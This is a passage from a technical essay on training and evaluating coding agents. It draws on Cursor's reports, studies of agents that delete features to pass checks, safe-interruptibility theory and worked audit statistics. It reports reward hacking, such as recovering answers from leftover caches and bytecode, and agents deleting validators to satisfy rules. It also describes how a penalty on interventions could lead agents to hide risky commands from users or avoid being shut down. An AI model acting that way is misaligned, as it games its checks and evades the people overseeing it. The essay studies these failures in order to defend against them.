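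Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but users who want to get things done will object. Each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only as far as the reward captures what users want. In both of Cursor's examples, the user-based reward did not penalise the behaviour, and employees had to find the fault and change the training rules.

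### Longer tasks and later models

Most Composer users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between responses. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. Cassano says that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen its training cycle for this reason.

Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action caused a bad result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls, which barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The announcement doesn't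 report how real-time training has worked on longer tasks.

Composer 2.5 also found loopholes in simulated tasks. Cursor created some of these tasks by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the model to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party interface. Either solution could help a developer who had lost the source code, but in training the model was rewarded for finding traces of the answer. Cursor discovered both cases with agent-based monitoring tools.

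Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes milder side effects. During training, the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal tool. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

The report also shows how a company can reduce effort without discouraging work on hard tasks. Composer 2 loses reward for the tokens, tool calls and turns it uses, but each additional unit costs less than the one before. If x is the total effort and k and q set the shape of the curve, the penalty is

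[(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 3 to 8 units of effort adds 2.0 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 104 adds about 0.5. The model learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once, which is a real improvement if the calls are useful.

### Removing a fault by deleting the feature

An agent can exploit a loophole without being trained on the signal if its instructions tell it to satisfy a check. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, each adding a small feature to an open-source project. A violation might be a data module importing code from the web interface. Three models working in Claude Code then tried to repair the pull requests, five times each under every condition.

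When the models worked alone, they were told to review the change and fix any problems it introduced. They often did this by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which removed both the violation and the feature.

In the other conditions, a commercial checker called CodeAssure reported each violation's location and the goal of the repair. The checker can also warn the agent when it has removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with this deletion check turned on and off:

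| Model | Feature removed, working alone | With the checker, deletion check off | With the checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 runs | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Reporting the violations did not stop agents from deleting features. Haiku removed more features with the checker than without it, until the deletion check was on. The deletion check also increased the share of runs in which the repair compiled and kept the feature, from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's share rose from 85% to 93%, but that difference could be due to chance. The check raised the average cost of a repair by 13% to 42%, partly because agents needed a second session more often.

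The choice of measure changed which model looked better. Working alone, Fable removed the violations in 80% of runs and Sonnet in 72%. When Wynter stopped counting deletions as repairs, Fable's rate fell to 45% and Sonnet's to 47%. Training a model on the first measure would have rewarded those deletions.

Some agents removed features in ways that the deletion check didn't cover. Wynter inspected the changes in every run scored as repaired, including some from a comparison with another tool. In 21 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted the validator the pull request had added. The validator depended on the forbidden import, so deleting it satisfied the rule.

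The checker's reports could also make an agent less thorough. In one pull request, a change to a function had broken four calls to it, but the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed all four calls in every run without the checker.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. The scoring program didn't use the checker, but the same team built both. Wynter wrote the test for each planted violation before running the agents, but added the rules for emptied files and reverted renames after reviewing the results. Those rules changed nine runs from "repaired" to "feature removed". The comparison between runs with the deletion check on and off is fairly convincing because the agents, instructions and scoring stayed the same.

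### The risk of penalising interventions

A penalty for each intervention falls when the agent behaves better, but also when people notice less or choose not to act. Suppose an agent takes 100 unwanted actions a month and users stop half of them. Training could halve the number of interventions in two ways:

| | Unwanted actions | Stopped by users | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 50 |
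| Agent behaves better | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Users notice less | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although three times as many unwanted actions go ahead in the last one. In the earlier example, recall fell because users became careless on their own, but here training could favour behaviour that makes them miss more. An agent might put a risky command deep in a long script or finish a refactor before anyone could read the first file. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone, because training can reinforce any behaviour that happened to be followed by fewer interventions.

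Cursor's two examples show that a coding model in everyday use can learn to avoid penalties without doing better work. Neither shows a model hiding unwanted actions from its users, although that danger follows from how the penalty works.

### Ignoring interruptions or counting them

Researchers have studied the related theoretical problem of how to interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. An outdoor job therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the outdoor work matters more.

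The proof uses an even simpler choice. An agent can earn 1 per step on a route where a person may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying away. Each later step counts half as much as the one before, so the totals are 2 and 1.8 if nobody interrupts. If a person interrupts at least half the time, the first route is worth 1.75 or less. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will then choose the second route, where a person can never stop it. A coding agent might similarly choose a slightly worse method that doesn't trigger a permission prompt.

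Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all possible next actions

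Sarsa target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action that actually occurred

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action in that situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a person takes over in s′, the person chooses the action taken there. Sarsa includes the consequences of that action and may learn to avoid s′. Q-learning uses the best action the agent could have taken, so the takeover doesn't lower its estimate.

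Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. People therefore can't interrupt it every time from the start, but the probability of an interruption can gradually approach 1. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

This protection disappears if the team puts the intervention into the reward. RLIF, the method that Luo and colleagues tested on robots, sets the reward to −1 just before an intervention. A Q-learning agent would then learn to avoid interventions too, because the penalty is part of its task.

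Coding agents usually learn by other methods. Cursor trained Composer 2 with a policy-gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that lead to high rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that such methods, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible without modification. It attributes the difference to Sarsa learning only from its current behaviour, while Q-learning can also learn from other behaviour.

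In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) dispute that explanation. They show that a version of Sarsa also ignores takeovers if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen. By contrast, under methods that search for the highest total reward, the agent may gain by moving to situations with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, or by changing its behaviour just enough to avoid triggering a takeover.

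These results come from proofs and simple simulated environments, and their assumptions don't hold for a language model working in a large repository. They still show what a team gives up with either choice. An agent that ignores interventions has no reason to avoid them, but it also learns nothing when a developer stops it from deleting the test data.

A better approach is to use interventions to find unwanted actions and penalise the actions themselves. When a developer stops a deletion, the team can write a check for that kind of command and apply the same penalty whether or not anyone steps in. The agent then gains nothing by getting the command past a tired user, if the check detects it.

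Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted sessions from the training data is likely to introduce a bias. If users stop risky commands mainly when they are about to cause damage, the remaining sessions will make those commands look safer than they are.

### Defences against reward hacking

The first defence is to record an outcome for every session, even if it is "unknown". Suppose the team's old agent has 50 failures, 850 successes and 100 sessions without a result. Leaving out the sessions without a result gives a failure rate of 5.6%. The true rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 100 succeeded, to 15%, if they all failed. A new agent has 30 failures, 770 successes and 200 sessions without a result. Its reported rate is lower, at 3.8%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, so the team can't tell whether it is better.

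Cursor faced a similar choice about runs that exceeded the maximum length. Some researchers leave these runs out of training, but Cursor saw no benefit from this in small experiments and kept them in. Its report also cites a study in which leaving them out made the model's outputs grow too quickly, as one might expect if the model can avoid a penalty by running too long.

A team should also keep at least one signal out of training. If it trains on edit persistence and dissatisfied replies, it could reserve verified follow-up fixes for evaluation. If the first two improved but the third didn't change, that would suggest the agent had found a loophole, though the team would have to wait several weeks to find out. The reserved signal should miss different faults from the training signals, because measures that all depend on users noticing a fault could improve together when users stop looking.

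Wynter's separate scoring program shows the value of a second measure. In 24 of 748 runs, the checker reported that the violation was gone but the scorer still found it. More than half of these cases came from gaps in two of the checker's rules. Even a reserved signal becomes less independent if the team keeps using it to choose between versions. Cursor's release tests could have this problem, because the company may run them several times a day and releases only the models that do well.

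The team should track how often the agent asks a question, declines a task, makes an invalid call or deletes a file. These rates are available immediately and can reveal a change well before a slower signal does. If an agent edits files in response to 70% of requests, and the team compares two versions on 10,000 requests each, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10,000) = 0.65 percentage points

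A fall of two points would therefore stand out after one batch. It could still be harmless, for example if users had started making vaguer requests, so someone should read some of the sessions before changing the reward. Adding a target for the editing rate might only teach the agent to make trivial edits.

Reviewers should audit a random sample of sessions that drew no complaint. Suppose 1,000 sessions produce 60 complaints, of which 45 are justified. Reviewers read 94 of the 940 sessions without complaints and find unwanted actions in five. Scaling up gives about 50 such sessions, so complaints caught 45 out of about 95, or 47%. Because the sample found only five cases, the true number of such sessions could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 110. A larger sample or several months of audits would narrow the range.

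The reviewers should read the commands and the changed code, because an agent's summary can leave out what they are looking for. Wynter found the 21 deleted validators by inspecting changes that the scoring program had accepted as repairs.

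## Whether one objective can serve every team, and how to choose

Audits and reserved signals make a loss signal harder to exploit, but a team still has to decide which signal to lower. One objective may not suit every team, because teams disagree about which actions are unwanted, each signal detects only some unwanted actions, and a missed or late detection harms some teams far more than others.

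### Why teams need different objectives

Some popular open-source projects give coding agents rules that contradict those of other projects. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched 22,854 active GitHub repositories for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, two files in which developers write rules for agents. About a quarter (26.3%) had at least one of the files, and an estimated 77.8% of those prohibited something. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbade agents to credit an AI, but 59 repositories required it. Whether an agent should sign its commits therefore depends on the project.

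The percentages are rough because a language model classified the rules, and its subject categories matched a human reviewer's at most half the time. Some rules are also widespread; about half of the projects with instruction files had a rule about verifying work before declaring it finished.

Even teams that agree on the rules may need different signals. Tests miss an unrequested refactor that preserves behaviour, while a developer who approves a patch may miss a misread date that a test would catch. The harm from a miss varies too. The developer of a prototype will probably notice the wrong date on the next run, but in a payroll system, thousands of people might get their wages on the wrong day.

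A team's total cost is a sum over all kinds of unwanted action:

cost to the team = sum of (number of actions of each kind × cost of one such action to the team)

Suppose two agents make different mistakes:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested refactors per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 2 |
| Production faults per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 3 |
| Cost if either mistake takes 2 hours to fix | 22 hours | 10 hours |
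| Cost if a refactor takes 1 hour and a fault 20 | 30 hours | 62 hours |

A team should choose Agent D if faults do it little harm and Agent C if they do it serious harm, so no single ranking is right for every team. But if Agent D made fewer mistakes of both kinds, every team should choose it, however harmful each kind is to them. The argument against a universal objective therefore applies only when one agent makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other.

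### Rewarding only what a team can measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why homeowners rarely pay building contractors a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the finishing date is easy to check. Their answer is that homeowners also want things they can't measure, such as attention to detail. Suppose the contract is

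pay = α × measured result + β

where β is a fixed fee and α is the strength of the bonus. The contractor has one supply of attention to divide between speed and detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so for a fixed fee the contractor will work that long and divide the time however the homeowner asks. They also assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless.

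If α is positive, the contractor earns money for time spent on speed but not on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. If α is negative, the contractor neglects speed and also works less. The best α is therefore zero, however accurately the homeowner can measure the finishing date.

An agent fixing the invoice dates can likewise use its tokens to make the tests pass or to find out which customers write the day before the month. If training rewards only passing tests, it will favour runs that use all their tokens on the tests, and customers whose date formats aren't tested will get incorrect invoices.

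The result doesn't transfer exactly, because a model in training has no wage and no working hours. Setting α to zero just means leaving that signal out of training. Rewarding the measured task can also be the right choice if it helps with the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher whose employer can measure progress in basic skills (task 1) but not in higher-order thinking (task 2). If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for basic skills is

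B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the teacher, and negative if it makes the other easier. C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking gets harder as effort rises. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 14.

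Reproducing a bug before fixing it helps a coding agent both pass the tests and fulfil the request. Rewarding test results is therefore safer on tasks that require the agent to reproduce the bug than on tasks where it can pass the test with a special case. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) cites evidence that employees shift their effort towards the tasks that earn a bonus.

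A signal can mislead even if the team records every event correctly. Suppose a rollback in the payment code costs 20 hours and one in an internal report costs 1 hour. The agent has ten units of checking to spend:

| Where the agent does its checking | Rollbacks prevented | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | 3 | 3 |
| Payment code | 2 | 40 |

An agent trained to minimise rollbacks will check the reports, even though checking the payment code would save 37 more hours. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that incentives based on a measure other than the employer's own objective generally fall short of the best possible result, by an amount that depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

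*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later described performance measures by their distortion and risk. Counting rollbacks over a longer period would make the total less noisy, but the agent would still check the wrong code. At a company whose reports go to a tax authority, a faulty report might also take 20 hours to deal with. Checking the reports would then save 60 hours, and the rollback count would lead the agent to the right choice. The same signal can therefore suit one team even if it distorts another's work.

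### What a common objective would offer

A common objective would make agents comparable, and it would suit model developers, who can hardly train a separate model for every customer. It might also give misleading scores less often than the economic theory suggests. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents on six measures, including instruction following, tool use and formal checks such as tests. Across 15 systems, agents that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, with pairwise correlations from 0.40 to 0.96. When one agent is better on every measure, customers can prefer it without agreeing on priorities.

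One model judge assigned five of the six scores, which may have made them more similar. A correlation across existing agents also doesn't show what would happen if a company trained its agent on only one of the measures.

Teams with a common objective could pool their data. One team might see five rollbacks in 200 sessions, too few to compare two versions of an agent. A hundred such teams that define rollbacks the same way would see about 500. But pooling reduces only random error. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes runs in which an agent returned the same wrong patch in all five attempts at a task. A dashboard that counted submitted patches would show a steady result for that agent, and more data would make the count more precise without revealing that the patches were wrong.

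A shared definition would also make it harder to choose a signal because it makes the agent look good. If developers roll back 2.5% of an agent's changes but tests fail after 10% of them, a manager who has to defend the purchase may prefer to report the rollback rate.

Teams can keep most of these benefits by reporting a few common measures while each optimises its own signal. *AgentX* (2026), a system of agents that improve a company's recommendation software, does roughly this. Each business area, such as advertising or live streaming, has its own core measures and limits, and all areas share a small set of stability measures. A team can also write down its main signal and its reason for choosing it before seeing any results, so that it can't easily switch to one that looks better.

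### Adding the signals together

A team could try to avoid choosing a signal by adding them all up. Phoenix (2026), in *Synthetic Loss Functions for Agent Swarms*, proposes a sum of seven terms, each of which counts unresolved problems in the software:

| Term | Suggested weight |
|---|---|
| Regressions (old problems that return) | 3.0 |
| Departures from the specification | 2.0 |
| Faults in the code's architecture | 2.0 |
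| Type and style-rule errors | 1.5 |
| Failing, flaky or missing tests | 1.0 |
| Unknowns, such as code changed without tests | 1.0 |
| Operational problems, such as memory leaks | 0.5 |

The term for unknowns is a good idea because it gives the agent a reason to reduce work that no other term can measure. But the weights fix how much each term counts relative to the others, so one regression counts as much as six operational problems.

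Suppose one version of an agent leaves two regressions, for a loss of 6. Another leaves one departure from the specification and six operational problems, for a loss of 2 + 3 = 5, which is slightly better. A team whose customers depend on the service overnight might give operational problems the same weight as regressions. The second version's loss would then be 2 + 18 = 20, more than three times that of the first.

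Phoenix acknowledges that there is "no universal weighting" and suggests changing the weights as a project develops, for example by tolerating more unknowns early on. Each team therefore still has to decide what matters most when it sets the seven weights. The sum can also count one mistake several times. A change that brings back an old bug, contradicts the specification and fails a test adds 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points.

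*AgentX* uses a similar score with eight terms. Manual intervention gets 18% of the weight, and a task loses all of it at the first intervention, so further interventions don't lower this term. This suits a company that wants its agents to work with as little human help as possible. If developers work beside an agent and answer its questions, most tasks would lose those 18 points. Another 20% of the weight goes to errors in C++ and in the company's own language for ranking items, which would be irrelevant to a team that uses neither language.

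Equal weights are also a choice. Podivilov and colleagues average their six measures, and by this average the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well in two harnesses, Claude Code and one made by Explyt, their own company:

| | Explyt's harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checks | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| End result | 66.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool use | 83.0 | 58.0 |
| Average of all six measures | 70.2 | 70.1 |
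| Average if formal checks count twice | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| Average if tool use counts twice | 72.0 | 68.4 |

Each harness has only 32 sessions, so the gap in formal checks comes from three of them. But the near-tie clearly depends on the weights. Podivilov and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between two DeepSeek models with nearly the same average. V4 Pro was better at pausing when told to and staying within file boundaries, while V4 Flash finished more of the work.

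A composite score may not measure what its designers intended. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) combined pass rates with a penalty for regressions and a measure of tool efficiency to predict an agent's reliability from a single run. The score did not track reliability over repeated runs closely enough to replace those runs.

### Usefulness as a shared goal

Teams could agree on a goal without agreeing on how to measure it. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents should aim for usefulness to the people who work with them, instead of success on ever harder tasks that agents complete alone. They divide usefulness into four parts, each with a formula that compares the agent's behaviour with something a person supplies:

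| Part | What the formula compares | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The agent's understanding of the task with the user's | The user's real intention |
| Steerability | The agent's behaviour after an intervention with the intended change | An example of the right response |
| Verifiability | The user's judgment of the result with the correct judgment | Both judgments |
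| Adaptability | Performance before and after the agent learns from experience | A measure of performance on the user's own tasks |

The formula for verifiability covers cases that complaints miss. If a reviewer approves an invoice function that misreads the date 03/04, the reviewer's judgment differs from the correct one, and the agent's score falls even though nobody objected. But the team can calculate this score only after somebody finds the mistake.

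Wang and colleagues recognise that human evaluation is expensive and suggest cheaper substitutes, such as simulated users and automatic measures of code readability. Like any other signal, these would need to be checked against local judgments. Usefulness to the user is also too narrow a goal for some teams, because failures can harm other people, such as customers who lose data in an outage. Wang and colleagues regard safety as emerging from the four parts, but a team that runs critical systems would be wise to measure it separately.

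### An audit of 200 sessions

To choose a signal, a team needs to know how often each candidate is right in its own work. In this invented audit, the team draws 200 recent sessions at random and has the people responsible for the code read them. They find unwanted actions in 40 sessions, or 20%. The team then checks which sessions each signal flagged:

| Signal | Sessions flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
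|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 60 | 24 | 40% (29–53%) | 60% (45–74%) |
| Test failures | 20 | 12 | 60% (39–78%) | 30% (18–45%) |
| Rollbacks | 5 | 5 | 100% (57–100%) | 12.5% (5–26%) |
| High iteration counts | 70 | 16 | 23% (15–34%) | 40% (26–55%) |

High iteration counts are nearly useless as a signal. Of the 70 sessions they flagged, 16 had unwanted actions, while 70 sessions chosen at random would include 14 on average. Precision was 23%, only slightly above the base rate of 20%, probably because many long sessions were just hard tasks. Recall reached 40% only because the signal flagged over a third of all sessions.

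Interventions found the most unwanted actions, but 36 of their 60 flags were wrong. Rollback flags were all correct but missed 35 of the 40 sessions with unwanted actions. The choice of signal also determines how good the agent looks, since the share of the same 200 sessions flagged could be 2.5%, 10%, 30% or 35%.

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. If p is the observed share and n is the number of sessions behind it, the limits are

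[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

For precision, n is the number of flagged sessions, and for recall it is the number of sessions with unwanted actions, which is 40. Rollbacks had perfect precision, but they flagged only five sessions, so their true precision could be as low as 57%.

These intervals assume that the sessions are independent. Jarmak describes making this mistake in a comparison of 370 pairs of tasks, which came from only 46 repositories, and reporting an interval that was too optimistic as a result. Suppose the 200 sessions came from 20 developers with 10 sessions each, and sessions by the same developer have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then worth only

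200 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 105 independent sessions

The interval for the 20% rate of unwanted actions widens from 15–26% to 13–29%. A team can reduce this widening by sampling more developers and fewer sessions from each.

Reviewers should not know which signals flagged a session, since they might look harder for mistakes in the flagged ones. It also helps to have two people read some of the same sessions and compare their findings.

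### Why the audit must include unflagged sessions

If the team had read only the 60 sessions with interventions, it would have found 24 of the 40 sessions with unwanted actions and missed the other 16. It could have calculated the precision of interventions but not their recall. Reading every session flagged by at least one signal wouldn't be enough to calculate recall either. The table contains 57 correct flags for the 40 sessions, so some sessions had several flags, and anywhere from 0 to 16 may have had none.

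A team can still read a larger share of the flagged sessions if it scales up each group's results separately, as in the earlier audit of complaints. Suppose the agent runs 2,000 sessions a month, with interventions in 600 of them, and reviewers read 100 sessions with interventions and 100 without:

| | Sessions in the month | Sessions read | With unwanted actions | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
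| Intervention | 600 | 100 | 40 | 240 |
| No intervention | 1,400 | 100 | 11 | 154 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 51 | 394 |

The estimated rate of unwanted actions is 394 ÷ 2,000, or about 20%, and the recall of interventions is 240 ÷ 394, or 61%. Without scaling up, the team would have calculated a rate of 26% and a recall of 78%.

### Counting the cost

The audit so far treats all unwanted actions as equally bad. Suppose that each of the 5 rolled-back sessions cost 20 hours of repair work and each of the other 35 cost 1 hour. The total is

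5 × 20 + 35 × 1 = 135 hours

Rollbacks flagged 100 of these hours, or 74% of the total, although they caught only 12.5% of the cases. The audit is consistent with anywhere from 5% to 26% of unwanted sessions ending in a rollback, which would put the share of hours flagged between 54% and 88%. Uncertainty about the hours themselves would widen this range.

The other signals' shares depend on which sessions they flagged. If developers intervened in none of the five time-consuming sessions, interventions captured 24 hours, or 18% of the total. If they intervened in all five, interventions captured 119 hours, or 88%. The team should record every signal for each session, because monthly totals can't distinguish these cases.

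A rollback also comes after the damage, so by the time the team learns from rollbacks which agent causes the larger losses, it has already lost the 100 hours. A less precise signal may be more useful if it appears during the session, while somebody can still act on it. For example, if interventions prevented half of the damage in the most harmful sessions, they would save 10 hours each time, enough to make up for many needless interruptions.

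### Rare and severe actions

An audit of this size says very little about disasters. Suppose the reviewers find no severe action, such as the deletion of a customer database, in the 200 sessions. If severe actions occur at rate r, the chance of finding none is

(1 − r)²⁰⁰

If 1.5% of sessions included a severe action, an audit of 200 sessions would still find none about 5% of the time. A clean audit of that size is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1.5%, which would mean 150 severe actions a month for an agent that runs 10,000 sessions a month. As a quick rule, after n sessions without a severe action, the rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need to read 30,000 sessions and find no severe actions. At 15 minutes each, this would take 7,500 hours.

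Even a rate that low could matter. If a severe action causes a loss of 5,000 hours and happens once in 10,000 sessions, the average loss is half an hour per session. All the unwanted actions found in the audit caused a loss of 135 hours over 200 sessions, or about 0.7 hours per session.

A rate is the wrong tool for actions like deleting a production database, because an agent can lower its average by avoiding many small mistakes and still delete the database once. Teams need hard limits, such as denying the agent permission to delete the database. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the related conclusion that employers should place the tightest restrictions on employees whose performance is hard to measure, because a restriction can replace an incentive.

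If a severe action happens anyway, the team should hold an incident review to find out how the agent got permission and which check failed. The audited rate would barely reflect the severe action, since one more bad session in 200 would raise it only from 20% to 20.5%. The team should also review severe actions that a limit blocked, since the next attempt may take a route that the limit doesn't cover.

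### Developers working beside an agent

Interventions are a sensible main signal for teams whose developers watch the agent work. They arrive within seconds and had the highest recall in the audit. The team should count only interventions in which the developer objects to something the agent did, and compare them on tasks of similar difficulty. Leaving out cases where the developer answers the agent's question or changes their mind would probably remove many of the 36 false flags.

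The team can repeat the random audit every quarter to check whether developers still notice as large a share of unwanted sessions. Small changes in this recall will be hard to detect. With 40 unwanted sessions in each audit, the standard error of the difference between two audits is about 11 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. A fall from 60% to 35% would be more than twice the standard error.

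The team should change its main signal after a fall that large, or when developers start leaving the agent to work alone, since the intervention rate will then drop whether or not the agent has improved. Until it finds a better daily signal, the team can use the audited rate of unwanted actions, even though it is available only once a quarter.

### Unattended bulk migrations

Suppose an agent replaces an old date library in 1,000 software components overnight. Nobody is there to intervene, so the intervention rate will be zero however well the agent does. But the required behaviour is easy to specify, because each component should do the same thing after the migration as before it. The best main signal is therefore the share of components that, after the agent has finished, fail a test it can't edit.

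Strong incentives also suit work that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis favours giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a large bonus for the first worker doesn't draw effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. A team could likewise optimise a migration agent heavily on test results without using the same signal for the agent that helps its developers design new features.

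The team needs a check for faults that the tests miss. An automatic rule can reject any change to files outside an approved list, as one of the formal checks in AgentLens does. People should also read a random sample of the changes that passed. If 30 of the 1,000 components fail their tests and reviewers find faults in 2 of 50 changes that passed, this suggests that about 39 of the 970 components that passed are also faulty, though the true number could be anywhere from about 11 to 131.

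The agent may also repeat the same mistake in many components. For example, if it misunderstands how the old library handled 03/04, it may mishandle that format in every component that uses it. A trial on 20 varied components would expose some of these mistakes before the agent could repeat them hundreds of times.

If later samples confirm that the tests miss more faults than they catch, the team should stop using test failures as its main signal. It could then use the share of sampled changes that reviewers reject, at least until it has better tests.

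### Changes to production infrastructure

An agent that changes servers, networks or databases may cause very few failures, but each can take a lot of work to repair. The main signal should be the hours of repair work per change, whether the team rolled the change back or fixed the failure another way. A count of failures would treat a ten-minute rollback and a day-long outage as equal.

Hard limits are necessary here because the team can't wait for a disaster to learn that its agent is unsafe. In *AgentX*, agents may change only the settings on an approved list, and each change reaches a small part of the system first and goes no further if monitoring detects instability. The system also blocks changes that cause severe deterioration, refers those that cause moderate deterioration to a person, and only records changes in less important measures.

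This design allows a moderate deterioration if the expected benefit is large enough, which would be risky for infrastructure. That rule may be reasonable for a list of recommended videos, but it is much less reasonable for a change that weakens a database's backups, where the benefit is immediate and the harm may appear only after a failure.

To check the main signal, engineers can review changes stopped during the trial period and any forbidden actions the agent attempted. These events show what might have happened without the limits. A low repair cost is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the agent is careful or that the limits have blocked its mistakes so far.

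The team will need another signal if production failures become too rare to compare versions of the agent. Suppose two versions each make 400 changes a quarter, and 4 of the old version's changes fail in production compared with 8 of the new version's. The difference of 4 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.5. If monitoring stopped 20 of the old version's changes and 40 of the new version's during the trial period, the difference would be about 2.6 times its standard error. The team could then compare versions by the share of changes stopped in the trial, as long as it uses the same monitoring thresholds for both.
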